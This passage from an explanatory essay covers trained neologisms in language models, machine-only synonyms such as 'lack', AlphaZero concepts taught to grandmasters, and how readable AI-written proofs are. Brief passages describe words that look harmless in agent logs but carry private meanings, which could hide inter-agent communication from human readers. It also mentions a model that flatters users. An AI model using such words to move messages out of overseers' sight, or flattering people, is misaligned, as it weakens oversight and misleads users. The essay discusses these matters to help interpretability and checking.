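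Longer descriptions did much better and closed 83% of the gap, but that figure overstates how well Gemma described the words. The researchers asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote a single instruction from the replies. Gemini could therefore see how Gemma behaved as well as how it described itself. When asked what flattering answers were like, Gemma called them "almost robotic" and overly formal, or witty and evasive. But many of its replies lavishly praised the questioner's intelligence, and Gemini's instruction, which closed 100% of the gap, began with a warm compliment to the user. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

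A description can also score high without doing the same thing as the word. The instruction for wrong answers was for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap because gibberish is not a correct answer. But the training answers were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, not meaningless. Plug-in evaluation can reject a description that has no effect, but it checks only the one quality the researchers chose to measure.

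### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early, informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms for its word for single-sentence answers. The second was "lack". Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, recalls that they first took this as a negative result. But when they then asked Gemma for a "lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap by the formula above. Its tiramisu recipe, for example, shrank to a few words: mascarpone, coffee, ladyfingers, repeat.

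The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that looks unrelated to people but affects the model in the same way as the new word. According to Hewitt, "lack" matched the new word better than the obvious description did, since asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same clipped tone.

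The later tests make it unlikely that just any odd noun in the request would shorten the answer. A "record answer" averaged 42.8 sentences, the same as no request at all, while a "text answer" averaged 17.7. It is less clear whether people would also understand the synonym, or how many models share it. Google built both models, so they may have picked up the association from similar training. The paper reports no test of what people would expect from a "lack answer", and some might well guess that it means an answer with most things left out.

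Gemma's explanation for the synonym was useless. It described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included a pronunciation. The researchers nearly threw the list away because of this explanation.

The synonyms for the long-answer word show the opposite problem. "Detailed", "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous" are words a person would choose without thinking to check them. But "detailed" did not make Gemma's answers longer, and the best of the eight synonyms closed only 24% of the gap. How sensible a word looked to a reader was a poor guide to its effect on the model, in both directions.

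This makes familiar wording a weaker reason to trust reasoning or messages. If one agent asked another for a "lack answer", a person reading the log would probably take it for a typing error and not expect the reply to leave things out. The words that Baronchelli's agents agreed on got their private meanings from the agents' shared history, which an investigator could in principle read, whereas "lack" needed no such history. But an investigator who suspects a word can test it in a prompt in a few minutes.

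Familiar technical words can affect a model more than their definitions do. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several models three worked examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ, and asked them to continue. Adding the word "XOR" raised accuracy substantially more than adding a sentence that defined it. For the reverse operation, XNOR, neither the name nor the definition helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models presumably had more chance to learn how to respond to it.

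### Fine-tuning and plain English

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (December 2025), Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared new words with two other ways of getting the same behavior from Mistral 7B Instruct. One was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of additional weights. The other was giving the model the English instruction that had produced the preferred answers. They tested two concepts, answers under 50 words and answers suitable for young schoolchildren.

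| Method | Numbers trained | Gap closed, short | Gap closed, child-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word | 4,096 | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 3,407,872 | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| English instruction | 0 | 94.8% | 85.7% |

The figure for fine-tuning is negative because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Judged by its median answer, it closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because they gave both methods the same training settings and didn't look for the best ones for LoRA. One practical advantage of the new word is that the model behaves as usual when the user leaves it out.

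The last row, which matters more for the question of vocabulary, shows that plain English did as well as the new word on one concept and clearly better on the other. This is not surprising, because the training answers came from an English instruction.

Most of the concepts Hewitt and colleagues tested were also ones people can already talk about. All seven of their main concepts came from short English instructions. They also tested five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. One of these was references to islands, for which a preferred answer to the question about promotion describes being surrounded by water, with no way to the "promotion mainland". On four of the five, the new word did as well as the English description it stood for, or slightly better. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains the new token on explanatory text instead of pairs of answers, but one of its examples,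 the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower with the name replaced, is also about something people can already talk about.

Even when a made-up word is useful, it may not need a trained vector. Hewitt and colleagues gave the model ten examples of a concept in its prompt and said they illustrated the word "~foo". On five of the concepts, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap, but Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%. A more capable model can evidently learn such a word from examples, much as a person would.

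### Combining new words

One concept in the study has no usable English description. Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma to give answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. This property is easy to define, but nobody could follow the definition as an instruction without running Gemini. They trained a word for it, "likely", together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. Some training examples asked for two or all three at once.

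Putting five examples in the prompt instead worked better than the new word for short answers, 92% to 74%, and about as well for numerical ones. But for "likely" the new word succeeded 67% of the time and the examples 28%. When the request combined all three conditions, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39. This score is the harmonic mean of the three success rates, which a single low rate pulls down sharply, not the share of answers that met all three conditions.

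Much of what the model learned about "likely" may just be brevity. Asking for a short answer produced a likely one 72% of the time, compared with 67% when asking for a likely answer. Hewitt and colleagues reply that when they asked for an answer both numerical and likely, only 4% of the answers were short. But only 24% of the answers to that combined request were likely, compared with 10% when they asked for a numerical answer alone. So the word conveys something besides brevity, though considerably less than the 67% suggests.

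Words trained separately can be harder to combine. When Park and colleagues used both of their words in one request, the answers stayed short, but the share of the gap closed for child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues had a similar difficulty with words trained in one fixed sentence. Two of these words used together closed 52% of the gap. When the researchers trained the words with 16 phrasings, including some with "not", and for about ten times as many steps, the figure rose to 76%.

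Berthon and colleagues deliberately trained each new word in varied contexts. Each word stood for a skill, such as one way of transforming a string of digits, and every training example required that skill along with others the model already had. Words trained this way worked together without joint training, both on the digit tasks and on a writing test that combines several language skills. A model seems to learn a reusable word when the training contexts vary, whereas from a single context it may learn little more than how to respond to that prompt.

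### Words the model can read but not write

In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, Gemma could read the new token but not write it. It could follow a request for a "~flattery answer", but it could not label a text "~flattery". This is a serious restriction on a word meant to convey to people what a model has detected.

In later work, Park and colleagues left their model free to write its new words. When they asked about the new word for "child-friendly", the model sometimes produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily" instead. It defined "poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect that the model was attempting to produce the new word but had never seen it in an answer. They didn't test these invented words with plug-in evaluation, which would have shown whether the words meant anything to the model.

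In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a small model learned tokens for the singular and plural of an invented noun, "wug". It could then write them, usually choosing the correct form after "one" or "three". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) adds a vector for writing the new word and trains it on questions where the model has to name or describe what it is shown.

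In all these studies, the researchers chose the concept and conveyed it to the model, so the concept isn't the model's own even if the model can write the word. To convey a concept from a model to a person, someone has to find it in the model first and then teach it to the person.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to carry a concept between a model and a person, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), used no words. It looked for ideas that people might lack inside AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

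AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search that explores where each move could lead. The search leaves a record of the line of play it preferred and of the lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept behind a plan would appear as a direction in the network's internal vectors, more strongly present along the preferred line. They therefore solved for a vector v that would

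minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's internal vector t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the one at the same point in a worse line. Minimizing the sum keeps most entries of v at zero. If the internal vectors had only two numbers, (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 1) on the worse one, then v = (1, 0) would separate them, 3 to 1, using only the first number. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

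This produces many vectors, and some of them represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in several ways. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

Then they tested whether each concept could be taught to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

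The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers approximated each concept vector twice, once using the main directions in the network's vectors for AlphaZero's own games and once using those for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the approximation from AlphaZero's games was always closer, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both filters. However, the novelty test compares positions that arise in games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up in play.

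Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

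| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke a small weakness in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, the weakness justified giving up the queen. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The grandmaster described a similar plan in another puzzle as "not natural".

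### How much the scores show

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Because scores change only by whole puzzles, these rises and falls give a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven as the published figure implies. It probably isn't pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker than reported, and it comes from only four people.

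A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. They may have improved because they had warmed up, or because they had learned to look for strange, quiet moves in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players this experienced look for such moves anyway. When they taught the AI students, they controlled for this by training some on random positions. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then took the same test, so we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or a general feel for AlphaZero's style.

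The filters also limit what we can conclude from the study about machine concepts in general. People in the study were taught a few concepts, chosen because another network could learn them quickly. The 97.6% of concepts that failed that test may include some that no person could learn, or may include nothing worth learning.

The grandmasters never got a word for what they were learning. Schut and colleagues later described the bishop concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for "strategic and prophylactic goals", meaning long-term and preventive ones, but that could describe a good deal of strong chess. They say that their explanations may not fully capture the concepts, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. If the grandmasters did learn the bishop concept, they learned it from examples and would have trouble teaching it without showing more examples.

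### Teaching with a comparison group

Long before language models, the AI pioneer Donald Michie set a standard for this kind of teaching. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, he called a system an "ultra-strong" learner in 1988 if it could communicate what it had learned in a form people could use. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues later gave the first experimental demonstration. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) turns the standard into a subtraction:

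effect of teaching = average score of people who saw the machine's explanations − average score of people who saw only examples

The chess study had no second group. The paper applied the test to explanations written by language models and concluded that these explanations are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing which cases to examine next.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group and reported a clear positive result. Its 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each move. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points, but one who first accepted three losses of 50 could then collect seven rewards of 400, for a total of 2,650. A simple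 learning program learned this second strategy after training on 1,000 networks.

The participants formed 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were copies of the program. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, picked one to learn from, watched that player's moves and then tried for themselves.

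In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it as a result. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and in nine of them it lasted through every later generation. About 30% to 50% of the players in those generations also wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. Nobody passed these written descriptions on, so the strategy spread by demonstration alone.

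This is much firmer evidence of transfer than the chess study, but for a much easier concept, which can be stated in four common words, "take the losses first". Pilot experiments found that only a narrow range of strategies was suitable, because people found simpler ones without help and couldn't learn or pass on ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. A new word would be most useful for a concept between these two studies in difficulty, which people can learn from examples but can't yet describe to each other.

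*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests how to measure whether a person has grasped such an idea. The model gives examples of, say, "superhuman chess concept 23" and quizzes the person to find gaps in their understanding. The person then has to predict whether the concept applies to positions they haven't seen. The neologism studies tested whether models responded to the new words, but didn't quiz people this way. Such a test would be simple to add. One group could learn to recognize "~likely" answers from labeled examples, while another sorted the same examples without any name. Comparing the two groups would show whether the word itself helps.

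## Do new terms make reasoning harder or easier to read?

Whether a name helps a reader depends partly on how the writer introduces it. The table gives three versions of a short argument about whole numbers, using "tidy" as a made-up technical term.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | The product of tidy numbers is tidy. The number 1,995 isn't tidy. So at least one of its prime factors isn't tidy. | 22 |
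| Defined at first use | Call a whole number tidy if it leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. The product of tidy numbers is tidy. The number 1,995 isn't tidy. So at least one of its prime factors isn't tidy. | 38 |
| Written out every time | The product of whole numbers that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 4 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. The number 1,995 doesn't leave a remainder of 1 after division by 4. So at least one of its prime factors doesn't leave a remainder of 1 after division by 4. | 55 |

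Without a definition of "tidy", a reader can see that the conclusion follows from the two sentences before it, but can't check whether those sentences are true. A reader who guessed that "tidy" meant "even" might not notice the mistake, because every sentence would still be true. The product of even numbers is even, 1,995 isn't even, and at least one of its prime factors isn't even. That reader would accept the argument but misunderstand what it proved.

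The reader only has to remember the definition of "tidy" to check every step. Two tidy numbers have the form 4a + 1 and 4b + 1, and their product is 4(4ab + a + b) + 1, which is also tidy. The number 1,995 is 4 × 498 + 3, so it is not tidy.

With the written-out version, the reader has nothing to remember but must compare four copies of a nine-word phrase to check that no number has changed. This is tolerable for three sentences but would be exhausting for thirty pages. All three versions use only familiar English words, but the shortest is the hardest to understand because it leaves out the definition.

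### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematicians faced this problem on a large scale on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program called the kernel can check step by step. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) puts the number of machine-checked papers at 162. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

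A certificate shows that a proof is correct, but it doesn't make the paper easier to read. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, includes her first reactions. She said the paper was impossible to read without help from AI. It mentioned earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from statements all over the paper. Defining the component at first use would have put that information in one place.

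Other early reactions were similar. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin" (quoted by theHigherGeometer on Mastodon, 2026). Henry Wilton, who had only glanced at the papers, was less sweeping and wrote that their quality seemed to "vary wildly" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

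These are reports from a few experts in the first days, not a count of undefined terms. Some of the problems they describe, such as irrelevant citations, have nothing to do with vocabulary.

### Are the proofs missing definitions?

Letovsky suspects that such proofs lack helpful definitions, drawing on his 1980s doctoral thesis about how people and machines understand programs. His thesis software searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a call to a named routine, which made the program shorter and put it in terms a programmer already knew. He suggests treating proofs the same way. A proof that uses a known concept such as "group" doesn't have to define it, because the shared library already does. If an AI keeps repeating a pattern without naming it, the proof gets longer.

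An example from before the release shows that the right definition can make a theorem easy to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes the theorem he considers his second best as "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes only a few pages.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, provides data that bear on Letovsky's idea. The study compiled 96 of OpenAI's 524 Lean projects and compared them with the human-written MathLib. It looked at named intermediate claims, which, like defined terms, save space only if the proof uses them often enough. If a claim's proof has p steps and the main proof uses it u times, the name makes the whole shorter when

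(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

A ten-step claim used three times satisfies the inequality because 20 is more than 4, but a claim used only once never does because the left side is zero.

By this measure, OpenAI's model names too many intermediate claims but often leaves repeated pieces of proof unnamed. Its intermediate claims made 40% of its proofs longer than they would have been without any, compared with 13% in MathLib and 26% in two human research efforts. Its names achieved only 31% of the available shortening, compared with 73% for MathLib and 61% for the human research code. Part of that gap comes from automated commands that write long stretches of proof, which no author can break up and name. Among proofs that didn't use such commands, the figures were 55% for OpenAI's model, 86% for MathLib and 82% for the human research code.

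This partly supports Letovsky, but the effect is small. Based on Aryal's averages, naming every repeated piece worth naming would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 5%. The extra length is very unlikely to explain why the experts failed. The measure also counts only identical copies as repeats. Mathematicians mostly write general lemmas, such as "the product of tidy numbers is tidy", which cover many cases that differ in detail, and the study couldn't detect where one of those was missing.

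A shorter proof also isn't always clearer. About three-quarters of MathLib's own intermediate claims are used only once, so they don't save space, but they can help a reader keep track of the argument's progress.

Aryal also measured how unfamiliar the wording was by training a simple statistical model on MathLib's text and recording how many bits it needed to predict each piece of other text. It needed 7.00 bits for OpenAI's projects, 6.67 for human research projects, and 5.15 for parts of MathLib left out of its training. Names accounted for 76% of the difference between OpenAI's projects and MathLib. Most of the unfamiliar naming therefore seems to come from doing new research in Lean, and only a little from having a model write it.

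Readers also have to remember where an earlier result came from. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI-written and human proofs for Euclid's *Elements* and found that the AI cited results from further back, at an average distance of 111.2 compared with 86.3 for the human proofs. The AI tended to build from foundational results where people would cite a convenient later one. The paper predicts that this makes the proofs harder to read but includes no test with readers.

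### From 17 million lines to 113,000

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced, shows that some AI-written proofs can be shortened by far more than 5%. Levent Alpöge produced the proof with Claude and released it on November 20. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no paper. He said he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. Within a day, other people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and two organizations that support Lean and MathLib had certified it.

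Five days after the release, a rewrite proved the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. Most of the original length was clearly unnecessary, though it's impossible to tell from the line counts how much of the reduction came from better definitions and how much from deleting waste. The rewrite is still far too long to read like an article. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared, but it reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove, so on its own it gives a readable argument with gaps.

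Other rewrites suggest that models can explain these proofs better than they did the first time. According to remarks quoted in another post by theHigherGeometer, most of the October papers were hard to read even for experts, but Claude produced a better-written version of the Unique Games proof on request. Models seem not to do this unprompted. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) reports the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that agents write much longer proofs than people would and rarely find how to reorganize them to make them readable.

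People have also turned AI proofs into readable mathematics, with very different amounts of effort. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes how five mathematicians produced a digested, checked version of an AI's argument within a day and explained how it related to earlier work. But in September, before the large release, theHigherGeometer called turning a model's proof of more than 100 pages into a proper article "a monumental and thankless effort". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve the citations and exposition of future papers.

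### Is an unreadable proof still a proof?

DeMillo and Lipton doubt that better packaging would be enough. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, simplifying and reusing its proof. In their view, a Lean certificate conveys only whether a proof was verified, and a machine proof that no one can read "fails to function as a proof at all". They also object that readers of the October papers had to spend days on the definitions before they could tell whether the model had answered the right question.

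*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* measured how much there was to check in an earlier OpenAI release of ten proofs. The files stating what had been proved came to 56,901 bytes and the proofs to 21.6 million, so a person who trusted the kernel had to read only about 0.26% of the material. However, a wrong definition would do the most damage in those files, and they introduced their own definitions of the key notions even where MathLib already had them. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the subject had checked that the statements meant what they should.

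Fukui, a psychiatrist who learned Lean to test his own proof, replies that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. He argues that people no longer need to check each step, but have to decide beforehand what the formal statement should be and work out afterward why it is true. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a position in between in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it.

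Aaronson treats the October papers as real mathematics. The day after their release, he wrote that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs and that the race to understand them had just begun. He expects mathematicians who understand the ideas to find new uses for them. He gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. He firmly rejects the view that companies should leave open problems alone so that mathematicians can enjoy them.

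This is partly a dispute about what to call a "proof". DeMillo and Lipton would withhold the word until people have absorbed the argument, while Fukui and Aaronson would not. None of them thinks a certificate supplies understanding. Mathematicians acted accordingly, responding to the release with seminars, written explanations and attempts to generalize the results, according to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026).

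### New concepts or old ones in new places?

An expert might need only better explanations if the proofs mostly combine known ideas, but readers will also need new words if the proofs depend on new concepts. First-hand accounts differ on which is the case, partly because they concern different results.

Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts that he found one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be further apart. The technique replaces a smooth geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He called the solutions "deeply creative", although they used his own technique.

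Leech and colleagues describe something similar in a result that came close to the Riemann hypothesis before the full proof. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) similarly judges OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It says the model assembled its strategy from a human research program, and it compares the proof to the chess program Stockfish, which extends human theory, rather than to AlphaZero.

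The Unique Games proof relies on a code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, that Moshkovitz called "completely new" and "bizarre". It was neither of the two she knew from earlier work. But she thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. If someone finds one, the strange code may be just an accident of how the model searched, and few people will need a name for it.

All of these constructions are defined in existing mathematical language, since otherwise Lean couldn't check them. The accounts therefore differ over which combinations of old ideas count as new concepts. That may become clearer once other mathematicians try to reuse the constructions.

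### Checking a new term

A rule against new terms would force writers either to write out the tidy argument in full or to use an old word for a new concept, which hides that the concept is new. The alternative is to allow new terms and check them. Four checks look practical, and each is supported by some existing test.

Lean requires every name in a formal proof to be defined by its first use, because a file that uses an undefined name doesn't compile. For ordinary prose, a program could list unfamiliar terms and look for a sentence that defines each one. But it would probably miss "tidy", which looks like ordinary English, just as a search for odd words would have missed "watchers" in o3's reasoning.

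A clear definition can still describe the wrong thing. Reusing an established definition reduces that risk. For example, Alpöge's proof establishes the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, and checkers used two independent tools to confirm the match.

Once a name is defined in a formal proof, the kernel prevents its meaning from changing unnoticed, but the accompanying prose can still differ from the proof. Aryal cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version. In one estimate, the written proof needs four additional derivatives and the formal result uses five. They conclude only that the certificate doesn't cover the argument exactly as written, not that the argument is wrong.

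A chain of thought has no formal version to compare with, so someone has to read each use of a word to work out what it refers to, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for o3. Even perfectly consistent use doesn't show that a term's definition is accurate, because a writer can define the term one way and always use it for something else.

Replacing a term with its definition can expose a mistake. Suppose the tidy argument continued, "The number 21 is tidy, so its factors 3 and 7 are tidy." This sounds reasonable, and it would be true if "tidy" had come to mean "odd". But by the original definition, 21 is tidy because it leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, while 3 and 7 are not tidy because they both leave a remainder of 3.

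Aryal's software does this kind of replacement for named claims in Lean, but it would make some MathLib proofs between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer. The software can calculate that length without writing out the expanded proof, which would be too long for any reader to use. In practice, a checker would have to replace one term at a time, and only one layer deep.

Plug-in evaluation makes the same kind of replacement in a language model's prompt and checks whether the model's behavior stays the same. If the behavior changes, the definition may still be correct, because a model can respond more strongly to a familiar name such as "XOR" than to a correct definition of it. Unchanged behavior doesn't prove the definition is right either, since the model may never have relied on that sentence. A deliberately wrong definition is a useful control. Replacing "tidy" with "leaves a remainder of 3 after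 division by 4" makes the argument's first sentence false, since 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1. A model that continues to the same answer without responding to the change probably wasn't using the sentence.

**A second reader who predicts the next step.** Anwar and colleagues' training method already rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict a model's output. For a new term, the useful figure is

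gain = share of steps predicted correctly with the reasoning − share predicted correctly without it.

If, hypothetically, a reader gets 70% of answers right with the reasoning and 65% with the question alone, the reasoning adds only five percentage points, however fluent it looks.

A reader can predict a conclusion correctly while misunderstanding a term. For example, a reader who thinks "tidy" means "even" can still predict the conclusion of the undefined version, because it follows from the logical form. The check should therefore also include applying the term to a new case, such as deciding whether 9 is tidy. By the definition it is, but the mistaken reader would say no.

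The second reader can also share the writer's private associations. "Lack" shortened answers from Gemini as well as from Gemma, so two models from one company might both pass this check even if a person couldn't understand the text. A model from another developer would be a better reader, and a person better still. DeMillo and Lipton propose a demanding test with people, in which the developer sends someone to a mathematics meeting to present one result, defend its definitions and answer the audience's questions. Few audiences would have time for 372 such talks, and a good speaker could still make a proof seem clearer than it is in the paper.
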